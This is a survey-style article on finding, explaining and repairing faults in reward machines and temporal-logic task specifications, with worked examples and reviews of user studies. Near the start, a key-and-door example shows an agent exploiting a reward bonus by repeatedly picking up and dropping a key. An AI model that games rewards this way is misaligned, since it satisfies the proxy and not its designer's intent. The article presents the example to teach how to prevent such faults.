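# Correcting Reward Machines and Temporal-Logic Task Specifications with Human Feedback and Counterexamples

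## What reward machines, temporal formulas and counterexamples are

A task specification is a formal statement of which behaviours count as doing a task. Agents that learn by trial and error are usually given reward code, an ordinary program that turns what the agent has just done into a number. Reward machines and temporal-logic formulas are two other ways to write a specification. A reward machine is a small diagram of states and arrows, with rewards on the arrows. A temporal-logic formula is a logical statement of what has to happen and in what order. People make mistakes in both, as they do in programs. Correcting a mistake means noticing a run where the specification doesn't match what its author intended, working out which part of the specification is responsible, and changing it.

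### Reward as a stand-in for the task

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step. It observes the current state s and picks an action a, and the environment returns a new state s′ and a numerical reward r(s, a, s′). The standard model, a Markov decision process, adds the probabilities with which actions lead to new states and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. The agent isn't shown how to do the task, but someone has to write r. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that this also holds for a robot in the physical world, which cannot perceive reward by itself.

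A task specification is a proxy for what its designer wants. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) explains that the two diverge when the designer writes a function that works in the situations they imagined and the agent then reaches situations nobody imagined.

Suppose an agent in a room with a key and a locked door should fetch a box from behind the door. The reward code gives a reward of 1 for the box, which ends the episode, and 0.1 each time the agent picks up the key, as encouragement. An agent that picks up the key once and goes straight for the box earns 1.1. An agent that repeatedly picks up the key and drops it for 100 steps earns about 5 before discounting. The best policy under this code is to keep picking up and dropping the key for as long as possible and fetch the box at the last moment.

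Roy argues that such a fix is often harder than it looks in a case this small, because rewards add up over time, discounting shifts their relative weight, and the terms of the sum compete, so changing one term can alter behaviour in places the programmer wasn't thinking about.

### The reward machine

A reward machine gives the reward a limited memory. It takes as input propositions, which are statements that are true or false at a given step, rather than the raw state of the environment. The labelling function L, a separate piece of code or a detector, determines from each step (s, a, s′) which propositions are true. The room example needs three propositions: *key* is true at the step where the agent picks up the key, *door* where it unlocks and opens the door, and *box* where it picks up the box. A trace is the sequence of labels from one run of the agent, for instance {}, {key}, {}, {door},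 {box}, where {} marks a step at which nothing relevant happened.

In its simple form, a reward machine is a tuple (U, P, δᵤ, δᵣ, u₀, F):

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which every run starts.
- P is the set of propositions.
- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of propositions that are true now, and returns the next machine state.
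- δᵣ is the reward function. It takes the same pair and returns a number.
- F is the set of terminal states, which end the run.

Definitions of reward machines vary slightly. In the general version of Toro Icarte and colleagues, each machine state outputs a reward function over s, a and s′ instead of a single number. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), the machine has one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for irreversible failure.

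Here is the machine for the room. On any input without an arrow it stays where it is and pays 0.

| Machine state | Proposition on the arrow | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key (initial) | key | holding key | 0 |
| holding key | door | door open | 0 |
| door open | box | box taken (terminal) | 1 |

The trace above takes the machine through *no key*, *no key*, *holding key*, *holding key*, *door open* and *box taken*, and the last arrow pays 1. Fidgeting earns nothing, since a second pick-up of the key meets no arrow in *holding key*. Even if the author had put the 0.1 bonus on the first arrow, the machine would pay it once, because no arrow leads back to *no key*. (One arrow drawn to the wrong state would, of course, give a faulty machine.)

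The memory matters to the learner because standard algorithms assume that reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the present step. Here the state of the room does not determine the reward. Suppose the door is sometimes open from the start of an episode. In one run the agent picks up the key, unlocks the door and walks up to the box. In another it picks up the key and walks through the open door to the box. Just before the agent reaches for the box, the room is in the same state in both runs, with the key in the agent's hand, the door open and the agent beside the box. But the machine gives a reward of 1 in the first run and 0 in the second, because in the second run no *door* event moved it out of *holding key*.

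Letting the agent see both the environment state s and the machine state u solves this problem. The pair (s, u) is (beside the box, *door open*) in one run and (beside the box, *holding key*) in the other, and each pair has one definite reward for taking the box. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that with these pairs as states, the task is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any reinforcement learning algorithm applies unchanged. Q-learning, for example, stores its estimates of future reward in a table with an entry for each (s, u) and action, instead of each s and action.

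A reward machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward. Adding states lets it express sequences, loops and conditions, but only those that a regular expression can describe. For example, Toro Icarte and colleagues note that no reward machine can count how many times the agent has reached a state. Reward machines also depend on labelling functions, which Parac and colleagues stress are noisy in real settings. A door sensor that misfires will make the machine change state at the wrong moment, even if every transition is correct.

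### Temporal formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how propositions must hold along an infinite trace. Its variant LTLf has the same syntax and applies to finite traces, which suits tasks that end. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, build it from the usual "and" and "not" plus two temporal operators:

- X φ ("next") holds at step i if step i+1 exists and φ holds there.
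- φ U ψ ("until") holds at step i if ψ holds at i or at some later step k, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including k.

Two more operators follow from these. F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F¬φ, where ¬ means "not". A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. With a fragile vase added to the room, and a proposition *vase* for the step at which the agent breaks it, the four operators work like this:

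| Formula | Reading | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X key | The agent picks up the key at the next step | {}, {key} | {key}, {} |
| F box | The agent picks up the box at some step | {key}, {}, {box} | {key}, {door}, {} |
| G ¬vase | The agent never breaks the vase | {key}, {door}, {box} | {key}, {vase}, {box} |
| ¬door U key | The agent picks up the key at some step and does not open the door before that | {}, {key}, {door} | {door}, {key} |

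Until requires its second argument to become true at some point, so the trace {}, {} also violates ¬door U key. The door stays shut throughout, but the key never comes. At the last step of a trace, X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next step. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces*, therefore distinguish this strong next from a weak next, which is true at the last step.

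One formula expresses the whole fetching task, F(key ∧ X F(door ∧ X F box)), where ∧ means "and". It requires that key is true at some point, door is true later, and box is true later still.

A program can turn any such formula into an automaton. Xiao and colleagues do it by formula progression. Read one step of the trace, then rewrite the formula as whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy; each distinct remainder becomes a state. Take ¬door U key. A step in which nothing happens leaves the formula as it was. A step with *key* leaves "true", since nothing remains to satisfy, and a step with *door* alone leaves "false", since nothing can rescue the trace any more. That gives an automaton with three states. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) describes the result as a monitor: the trace satisfies the formula if and only if the run ends in an accepting state, in this case "true".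 (Plain LTL needs Büchi automata, a kind that reads infinite traces.)

Progression on the formula for the fetching task produces four remainders, which correspond to the four states of the machine in the table. With a reward of 1 on the arrow into the last state, the automaton is that reward machine. But in the worst case the number of states grows doubly exponentially, as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for n temporal subformulas, so a one-line formula can compile to a diagram too large to read easily.

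Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces true-or-false propositions with thresholds on measured quantities and attaches time intervals to the operators. For example, G[0,10](distance ≥ 0.5) requires a robot to keep at least half a metre from an obstacle for the first ten seconds. STL also has a numerical score called robustness. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) defines it as positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it, with a size that reflects the margin of satisfaction or violation.

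### Two meanings of "counterexample"

In model checking, where a program compares a system with a formula, a counterexample is a run of the system that violates the formula. The formula is assumed to be correct, so a counterexample shows a fault in the system that needs fixing. Fionda and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot with the formula G(req → F deliver) ∧ G(low → X charge), which means that a delivery must eventually follow every request and charging must come immediately after every low-battery reading. Their violating trace is {req}, {req, low}. The robot delivers nothing, and its battery runs low at the last step with no charging afterwards.

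In automata learning, a counterexample is taken to show an error in the specification. The hypothesis is the current guess at the correct automaton, which is called the target. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) defines a counterexample as a trace that one of the two accepts and the other rejects. The hypothesis is too restrictive if it rejects a trace that the target accepts, and too general if it accepts a trace that the target rejects.

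The same trace can serve in both roles. Suppose the delivery robot produces {req}, {deliver}, {low}. It has delivered what somebody asked for, and the battery warning comes on at the last step of its shift. The formula rejects this run because X charge is false at the last step. One operator may conclude that the robot should have charged earlier. Another may see nothing wrong with the run, and that operator has found a fault in the formula, where a weak next would have been enough. The trace alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, because the difference depends on what the operator wanted.

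For correcting specifications, the useful counterexamples are runs on which the specification disagrees with its author's intention. A run that breaks a trusted formula can be called a "violating run" instead. For reward machines, there is an exact test for disagreement. Parac and colleagues sort traces into goal, dead-end and incomplete traces. A machine is valid for a goal trace if it ends in its accepting state, for a dead-end trace if it ends in its rejecting state, and for an incomplete trace if it ends in neither. Suppose an author counts walking through the open door as success. Then {key}, {}, {box} is a goal trace, but the machine ends in *holding key*, so the trace is a counterexample for that author.

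Learning theory also provides terms for the questions people can be asked about specifications. *Learning automata and transducers* (2020) describes the best-known learning algorithm, Angluin's L*, as an exchange between a learner and a teacher who knows the target. In a membership query, the learner presents one trace and asks whether it is acceptable. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a whole hypothesis automaton and asks whether it is correct, and the teacher either says yes or returns a counterexample. L* stops when the teacher accepts a hypothesis, and its running time is polynomial in the sizes of the alphabet, the smallest correct automaton and the longest counterexample.

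A human teacher can plausibly answer a membership query by watching one run and judging it. An equivalence query is much harder because it requires a verdict on every possible trace, and the target exists only in the teacher's head. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* notes that finitely many labelled traces generally don't determine the target, so membership queries can't simply replace equivalence queries. In practice, a bad run by the trained agent can serve as a "no" to an equivalence query.

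### The correction loop

Correction starts when somebody finds a run that went wrong. The next step is to find the cause. The specification may be wrong, the labelling function may have reported that a door opened when it didn't, or both may be correct and the agent may not have learned the task yet. If the specification is wrong, somebody has to explain the error in terms that a person can act on. In the robot's case, the explanation is that the formula requires a charging step after the shift has ended.

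Next, a person changes the specification by hand, or an algorithm relearns it from traces. This step is repair in the strict sense, as opposed to more training on the same specification. The changed specification needs to be checked against more than the trace that prompted the change, since an edit that fixes one trace can break others that were handled correctly before. Finally, the agent has to retrain, because until then it still follows the policy it learned under the old rewards. The retrained agent may fail in a new way, which starts the loop again.

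People work with reward machines and formulas partly because a legible specification is, plausibly, easier to correct than a program. A person can check the arrows of a four-state machine one at a time, and software can test an edited formula against old traces without training anything. Toro Icarte and colleagues originally argued for reward machines on different grounds. They wanted to expose the structure of the reward to the agent so that it could learn faster, and their experiments measured how much experience the agent needed and how good its policies were. Parac and colleagues call the structure of a reward machine interpretable, but confirming that requires human readers.

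There are also reasons to doubt that symbolic specifications are easier to correct than reward code. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) warn that there are no safeguards when a user misunderstands a formula, because the tool applies it whether or not it describes the behaviour the user wanted. The labelling function is still code or a trained detector, so faults in it are no easier to fix. And a programmer can fix the key-fidgeting bug by adding one variable that records whether the agent has already had its bonus. That variable does the same job as a reward machine's state, so reward code can do whatever a reward machine does. If symbolic specifications have an advantage, it has to be that people correct them faster, or leave fewer faults in them, than when they correct reward code for the same task.

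## Finding a failure, locating its cause and explaining it

People find bad runs by watching the trained agent, by searching a simulator for runs that break the formula, or by model checking a plan before any robot carries it out.

### Where bad runs come from

Watching the agent run is the simplest method, and it lets the observer judge what counts as a failure. But it is slow and misses rare failures. If an agent fails in one run out of a hundred, someone who watches 50 runs has about a 60% chance of seeing no failure (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Watching also covers only the policy that training produced, so it misses any loophole in the rewards that the agent has not yet found but may exploit after the next round of training.

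A search program can use a simulator to find failures by varying whatever it controls, such as starting positions, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles, until a run violates the formula. STL is useful here because its robustness score measures how close each run came to a violation. Under the rule to keep half a metre from an obstacle, a run whose closest approach is 0.9 metres scores 0.4, and one whose closest approach is 0.6 metres scores 0.1. The program therefore tries more runs like the second, until one violates the rule by scoring below zero. An unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that the robot will obey the rule, because the program may have missed a violating run, or the simulator may lack a condition, such as a slippery floor, that makes the real robot fail.

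A model checker covers every run of a finite model instead of a sample of runs. Its counterexamples list the values of the system's variables at each step. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) explain in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* that the user then has to work out by hand which part of the model caused the violation. The checker's guarantee applies only to the model. If the model of a plan is a grid of cells, the checker can't find a failure that depends on what happens inside a cell, and a more detailed model may have too many states to check.

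Simulation search and model checking both compare runs with the formula as written, so neither will return a run that the formula wrongly accepts. If nobody wrote a rule about the vase, a run in which the agent breaks the vase and fetches the box counts as a success. Both methods can still expose a formula that is too strict, as with the delivery robot at the end of its shift. To find out that a formula is too permissive, somebody has to look at runs that passed, or at traces that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects.

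### Four causes of the same bad run

Suppose the agent in the room fetches the box and breaks the vase on the way, and the author objects. Call the formula for the fetching task *fetch*. The author may or may not have added the rule G ¬vase. Four different faults can lie behind this one run:

| Cause | Formula in use | Recorded trace | Hand-checked trace | Verdict on the hand-checked trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
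| The specification is wrong | fetch | {key}, {door}, {vase}, {box} | the same | accepts |
| The labelling function misreports | fetch ∧ G ¬vase | {key}, {door}, {}, {box} | {key}, {door}, {vase}, {box} | rejects |
| The vocabulary has no *vase* | fetch | {key}, {door}, {}, {box} | the same | accepts |
| The agent is badly trained | fetch ∧ G ¬vase | {key}, {door}, {vase}, {box} | the same | rejects |

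The author can tell them apart with a recording of the run and the automaton for the formula:

1. Watch the recording and write down which propositions were true at each step, without looking at the log. Then compare this trace with the recorded one. If they differ, the labelling function misreported something.
2. Replay the hand-checked trace through the automaton. If the automaton rejects it, the specification agrees with the author about this run. The fault then lies in the labels if the two traces differed, and probably in the training if they didn't.
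3. If the automaton accepts the hand-checked trace, look for an acceptable run with exactly the same trace. If there is one, the vocabulary lacks a proposition. If there isn't, the formula is wrong.

A run can have several faults at once, so it's worth going on to the replay even after finding a wrong label.

Searching for an acceptable run with the same trace works because whether a formula accepts a run depends only on the trace. Without *vase* in the vocabulary, a clean run and a run that breaks the vase both produce {key}, {door}, {}, {box}, so any formula accepts both or rejects both. Parac and colleagues give the general condition that the labelling function must preserve enough of the history for the trace to determine the reward and the end of the episode. A good run and a bad run with the same trace prove that this condition fails. Not finding such a pair is weaker evidence that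 it holds, since the author may not have thought of the right good run.

Editing the formula is the right response only when the specification is wrong. If the detector missed the breakage, the recorded trace is the same as a clean run's, so a formula edited to reject it would also reject clean runs. The same happens if *vase* is missing from the vocabulary. The formula will then need a new clause, but someone must first add the proposition and build a detector for it. If the agent is badly trained, the formula already rejects the run, so making it stricter gains nothing and may rule out good runs.

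A rejected run with correct labels may have a cause other than poor training. To check, the author can script the agent's actions so that it gets the box without touching the vase, then compare the discounted reward of this careful run with that of the careless one (averaged over several runs if the environment is random). If the careful run has the higher reward, the agent could have learned a better policy and needs more or better training. If the careless run has the higher reward, the numbers on the reward machine's arrows are wrong, which is a fault in the specification even though the machine ends in the right state. If nobody can produce a careful run, the task may be impossible.

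On a long run, the machine states help to find the step where a failure occurred. Parac and colleagues call the sequence of machine states that a trace produces its traversal. In their example, an agent in a grid-world office has to visit the coffee machine and then the office. The trace {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} has the traversal u₀, u₀, u₁, u₁, u₁, u_A, where u_A is the accepting state. If the coffee detector fails, the machine stays in u₀. The recorded traversal then first differs from the hand-checked one at the second label, so that is the label to investigate.

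Some labelling errors occur by chance, without a bug. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) models each proposition's sensor with a sensitivity, the probability that it detects an event that happened, and a specificity, the probability that it reports nothing when the event didn't happen. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the event after a given reading. Suppose a vase detector has 95% sensitivity and specificity, and the vase breaks at 1% of steps. When the detector reports a breakage, the probability that the vase broke is 0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 16%. A single false report is enough to mark a whole run as violating G ¬vase, so an author who doesn't check the labels by hand will mostly be studying violations that never happened.

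Prob-IRM, the algorithm of Parać and colleagues, automates part of this judgement. It learns a new reward machine whenever the current one probably doesn't accept a trace that it should. This assumes that the agent always knows for certain whether an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal. In the procedure above, the author's verdict on the run provides this information. If the verdict were as unreliable as the sensors, it would be much harder to tell a faulty sensor from a faulty machine.

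### Failures that no single run shows

One trace was enough to show the broken vase, but a single trace can't show that a requirement about probability is violated. *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language* (Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2018) checks a Markov decision process of a warehouse robot against requirements such as "the robot enters the human zone with probability at most 0.3". A run in which the robot enters the human zone doesn't violate this requirement, which allows that in up to 30% of runs.

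Their small example is a grid of nine cells, numbered row by row. The robot starts at the charging station in cell 1, has to pick up parts in cell 8 and deliver them to cell 3, and stops if it enters the human zone in cell 9. Moves can go wrong. For example, a robot that tries to move east from cell 1 reaches cell 2 with probability 0.9 and ends up in cell 4, to the south, with probability 0.1. The mission plan leaves some choices of action open, and a counterexample is a way of making those choices that breaks the requirement. In this counterexample, the robot goes down to cell 7 and across to cell 8, then keeps moving north to cell 5 and back. Each time it tries to move north from cell 8, it again risks slipping into the human zone.

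If every slip has probability 0.1, the path through cells 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9 has probability 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.07. Each extra trip to cell 5 and back gives a longer path that is 0.81 times as probable as the previous one, so it takes eight paths in total to exceed 0.3. Feng and colleagues note that the number of paths can be doubly exponential in the size of the problem. The usual alternative to listing paths is a critical subsystem, a part of the model in which the probability of reaching the error state already exceeds the threshold. In this example, the critical subsystem contains six of the nine cells.

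A warehouse manager won't get much out of a diagram of states and probabilities, so Feng and colleagues generate sentences from the template "The robot ⟨action⟩ when ⟨proposition⟩". A mixed-integer linear program chooses the subsystem and the sentences together. (Such a program minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers.) Its variables are:

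- p_s, between 0 and 1, which tracks the probability of reaching the human zone from state s within the subsystem.
- θ_{s,α}, which is 1 if the robot takes action α in state s, and 0 otherwise.
- μ_{α,ι}, which is 1 if the explanation includes the sentence "The robot α when ι", and 0 otherwise.

The program minimizes the number of sentences, which is the sum of all the μ, under five constraints:

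- In the initial state, p is greater than 0.3, so that the subsystem really breaks the requirement.
- In the human zone, p = 1.
- For every other state s and action α, p_s ≤ (1 − θ_{s,α}) + Σ P(s, α, s′) · p_{s′}, where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. If the robot takes α, the first term is 0, and p_s can't exceed the weighted average over the next states. If it doesn't, the constraint has no effect.
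- For every other state s, p_s ≤ Σ θ_{s,α}, summed over the actions, so a state only contributes if the robot has a chosen action there.
- θ_{s,α} ≤ Σ μ_{α,ι}, summed over the propositions ι that are true in s, so at least one sentence covers each chosen action.

For the nine cells, this makes 9 variables p, 11 variables θ and 60 variables μ, one for each pair of an action and a proposition (5 actions and 12 propositions). Describing the subsystem's six cells one by one would take six sentences, but the program needs only four because "The robot moves south when north of pick-up area" covers cells 1, 4 and 5. In the other three sentences, the robot moves east when it is west of the pick-up area, moves north when it is in the pick-up area, and stops in the human zone. Another algorithm then follows the subsystem from the initial state and lists the sentences in the order they first apply.

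Feng and colleagues sketch a proof that the explanation is minimal, sound and complete, in narrow senses of these words. *Minimal* means that no smaller set of sentences would do. *Sound* means that each sentence matches the robot's behaviour in at least one state of the counterexample, and *complete* means that exactly one sentence describes the behaviour in each state. An explanation with all three properties can still mislead a reader. Feng and colleagues point out that the sentences overgeneralize, since the robot need not move south at every place north of the pick-up area. The four sentences also leave out the cause of the violation. Within the subsystem, the robot can enter the human zone only from the pick-up area, where it is trying to move north, so it must get there by slipping. The template for the sentences has no place for slips or probabilities.

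For the case study, they enlarged the warehouse, added a magnetic field that disturbs the robot's sensors, and lowered the permitted probability to 0.1. They compared their program with an earlier method that looks for the counterexample with the fewest states.

| Grid | States in the model | States in the counterexample | Sentences | Time | Time of the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 9 | 3 | 1.39 s | 0.11 s |
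| 20 × 20 | 400 | 39 | 3 | 4.43 s | 24.86 s |
| 30 × 30 | 900 | 29 | 3 | 1.54 s | over 1 hour |
| 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 79 | 3 | 17.45 s | over 1 hour |
| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 99 | 3 | 32.33 s | over 1 hour |

A counterexample described in fewer sentences isn't necessarily smaller. On the 20 × 20 grid, the earlier method found one with 19 states, about half as many. The evaluation had no human participants, so it's unknown whether an operator could find the fault in a plan from three sentences that represent 99 states.

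### Specifications that no controller can satisfy

If the author can't script a good run, the specification itself may rule one out. Raman and Kress-Gazit, in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, built an analysis for this case into LTLMoP, a toolkit that translates structured English sentences into LTL and tries to construct a controller. The resulting formula has the form φₑ ⇒ φₛ: if the assumptions about the environment hold, the robot behaves as required. Raman and Kress-Gazit distinguish three ways in which it can go wrong:

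- The requirements contradict each other whatever the environment does, as in "Always not porch" together with "Visit porch". Such a specification is unsatisfiable.
- Some permitted behaviour of the environment defeats the robot. If the robot has to be on the porch one step after it hears a whistle, a whistle in the bedroom defeats it, because another room lies in between. This specification is unrealizable, though the robot would manage if the whistle never blew.
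- The assumptions contradict each other. The implication is then true no matter what the robot does, and the toolkit returns a controller under which the robot stands on the porch for ever. This failure is easy to miss because the synthesis appears to have worked.

The analysis checks whether the initial conditions and the single-step rules are consistent, and whether each goal is compatible with those rules. It then adds the goals one at a time, attempts synthesis after each, and treats the goal at which synthesis fails as the cause. A separate computation checks for deadlock, where the environment can force the robot into a state with no legal move. The other possibility is livelock, where the robot can keep moving but never reaches some goal. The toolkit highlights the sentences involved.

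Highlighted sentences show which rules conflict, but not why. A short sequence of moves can demonstrate a deadlock, but a livelock goes on forever. Raman and Kress-Gazit therefore turned the demonstration into a game. The user moves the robot on a map, and the software sets the sensor readings according to a counterstrategy, a plan for the environment that defeats every controller. In one example, the robot starts on the deck of a house and has to keep visiting the porch. It may not enter the kitchen when it senses a person or the living room when it senses fire, and it never senses both at once. From the deck it can go to the kitchen or the bedroom. The software signals a person, which closes the kitchen, so the user moves to the bedroom. The software then signals fire, which closes the living room, and the user can only stay put or go back to the deck. After a few rounds it should be clear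 that the robot will never reach the porch.

The same specification also requires the radio to stay off, which has nothing to do with the problem. Raman and Kress-Gazit, in *Towards Minimal Explanations of Unsynthesizability for High-Level Robot Behaviors*, remove such rules by repeated testing. They take out one requirement at a time and put it back only if the rest becomes realizable without it. The remaining requirements form an unrealizable core. This test would remove the radio rule but keep the rule about fire, because without the fire rule the robot could reach the porch through the living room.

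An explanation of this kind can also point to an edit that the author wasn't considering. In a hide-and-seek example, the robot must start hiding after it finds the other player, and it may never hide and count at the same time. Synthesis fails because the environment can report that the robot has found the player while it is still counting. None of the rules for the robot needs to change. The specification is missing the assumption that nobody gets found during the count. (Algorithms can also propose such assumptions, which is a matter of repair.)

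Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem (2009), in *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies*, show that methods for explaining unrealizability can also explain conflicts with the specification writer's intention. A writer who thinks a formula wrongly forbids some behaviour can add that behaviour as a requirement. If the result is unrealizable, the explanation shows what prevents the behaviour. Counterstrategies can be large, and the paper proposes several ways to simplify them. Raman, Lignos and colleagues, in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, give the feedback in natural language for non-expert users.

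### Tests with people

Counterexamples can be shown in many formats. *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results* (2021) lists state diagrams, sequence diagrams, tables of variables and displays that step through a run. *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2022) names the difficulty of understanding model-checking results as one of the usability problems that limit the use of formal methods in industry.

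In their later user study, Kaleeswaran and colleagues tested an explanation tool with 13 automotive engineers at Bosch who knew some formal methods. The engineers had to find inconsistencies between a system's specification and the specifications of its components. They first worked on an airbag system using a model checker's raw output. After a video about the tool, they worked on an electronic power steering system using the tool's explanation. The explanation restated the conflicting specifications in a fixed form of English, named the components they belonged to, and showed the wrong value in the counterexample next to the expected one.

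| Engineers (of 13) who correctly identified | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, power steering |
|---|---|---|
| Both inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| All inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| The reason for the inconsistency | 4 | 11 |
| A fix | 4 | 9 |
| The behaviour expected instead of the error | 4 | 7 |

These numbers are encouraging, but the design is weak. There was no control group, and every engineer saw the explanation after practising on the airbag, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Other features of the design made it harder for the tool to show a benefit. Seven engineers rated the power steering system as difficult, while 11 didn't find the airbag difficult, and Kaleeswaran and colleagues had highlighted the inconsistent parts of the raw output to make it easier to read. The sample is also very small, and even if nobody did worse with the explanation,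 a rise from 4 to 9 out of 13 gives a p-value of 0.06 in an exact test on paired answers.

The same researchers surveyed 41 Bosch engineers, and 23 of them thought that more understandable notation would definitely increase the use of formal methods. One who disagreed argued that writing a formal model is the hard part, and that anyone who can write one can handle the notation.

Counterexamples did less well in a large user study of students learning to write specifications. Alcino Cunha presented the study at a seminar in September 2025, and Chechik, Kang and colleagues summarize it in the seminar's report, *Specification Engineering*. The students used Alloy, a formal specification language, with a web tool that draws a counterexample whenever an answer is wrong. Cunha and his co-workers had noticed that some students struggled to understand these drawings, so they compared them with other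 kinds of hints. No hint improved what the students retained, and only precise error locations improved their immediate performance. This fits the Bosch result reasonably well, because the Bosch tool also pointed to the faulty parts of the specifications. Showing where the error is may account for most of the benefit in both cases, although neither study looked at reward machines or at runs of a learning agent.

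Unrealizable cores also locate errors, but Shahar Maoz noted at the same seminar that very little research has examined how usable they are. He and Jan Oliver Ringert presented an exploratory case study of how people develop specifications for automatic synthesis. In the study, developing a specification in modules led to fewer unrealizability problems and faster debugging. Participants found incremental development more natural, and it made the specification easier to validate along the way.

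## How accurately people read formal specifications

People have to read a formula to edit it or to approve an edit that a program proposes, and papers on temporal logic often treat this reading as easy. For *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mention temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency", and found 25 that claim people can interpret formal specifications. Only three of the 25 cited social-science research to support their method, and none had anyone other than the authors try to read the specifications.

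The search may have missed papers that tested readers without using one of those words. Siu and colleagues cite a few older studies that tested readers. In one, computer scientists trained in the specification language Z often applied habits from everyday language when reasoning about formulas. In another, students on a specification course were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about implications and 63% about incomplete operations. All of these readers had some training in formal methods, which most people who use robots don't have.

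### Judging a whole formula

Siu and colleagues therefore tested 62 adults, most of them unfamiliar with formal methods. Each participant judged a random 30 out of 60 cases. A case consisted of a grid set up for a game of capture the flag and an STL formula that constrained the blue team's plans. To win, blue has to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding the red agents, which never move. Participants chose between three answers:

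- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

An invented formula shows how the third answer can be right. In a game where blue starts at home, F[0,20] flag ∧ F[0,20] home ∧ G[0,20] ¬red requires that, within the first 20 steps, blue is at the flag at some point, is at home at some point, and is never next to a red agent. Blue is at home at step 0, so it meets the second requirement before it moves and can then walk to the flag and stay there. (If red agents blocked every route to the flag, the second answer would be right.) The formula F[0,20](flag ∧ F[0,20] home) ∧ G[0,40] ¬red works because it requires blue to get home within 20 steps of being at the flag. The safety rule now has to cover 40 steps, which is easy to forget.

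On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, but answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid. The scoring was harsh in giving no credit to participants who saw that a formula was faulty but picked the wrong kind of fault.

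Participants tended to judge specifications valid. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications but wrong more often than right about those that let blue lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In the example above, a reader who pictures blue fetching the flag and walking home has found a plan that satisfies the formula and wins, but has not considered the plan in which blue stays at the flag. Rejecting a good formula wastes some time, but accepting a faulty one is more harmful for correction because an agent is then trained on it.

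Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones, with a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so when they were wrong. Familiarity was weakly associated with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28).

Siu and colleagues also varied the format of the specifications, showing some as raw formulas, some as indented English translations, and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but format made no significant difference to their accuracy. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols aren't the main difficulty, since the English version had none. Length and nesting made no significant difference either, although every formula was fairly short (17 to 49 symbols).

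### Practice with example runs

If readers stop at the first winning plan, it might help to make them look for more. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried this at the same laboratory with a simpler game, in which blue has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red piece. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, in one of three conditions:

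- The control group just answered.
- A second group had to draw example runs first. Before answering "valid", they had to provide three runs that satisfied the formula and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to provide one that satisfied the formula and lost.
- A third group did the same, but a monitoring program rejected any run that didn't satisfy the formula.

Of the 55 people who completed the experiment, Hurley and colleagues left out four who were thinking aloud and eight who had given up on the task.

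| Condition | Participants analysed | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Example runs, no feedback | 15 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Example runs with feedback | 15 | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. The groups were small, and the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit from feedback, since a rough 95% interval for the difference between the feedback and control groups runs from −6 to +16 points. Participants who drew runs spent about twice as long on the task, with little improvement in accuracy.

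The runs that participants drew give some idea of why. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs didn't satisfy the formula they were meant to illustrate. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with runs that satisfied it. A plausible explanation is that some participants drew three winning runs that satisfied the formula and concluded that it was valid, while others drew a losing run that the formula forbids and correctly answered "invalid" for a bad reason. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was suicidal and asking whether the formula would stop it from getting tagged.

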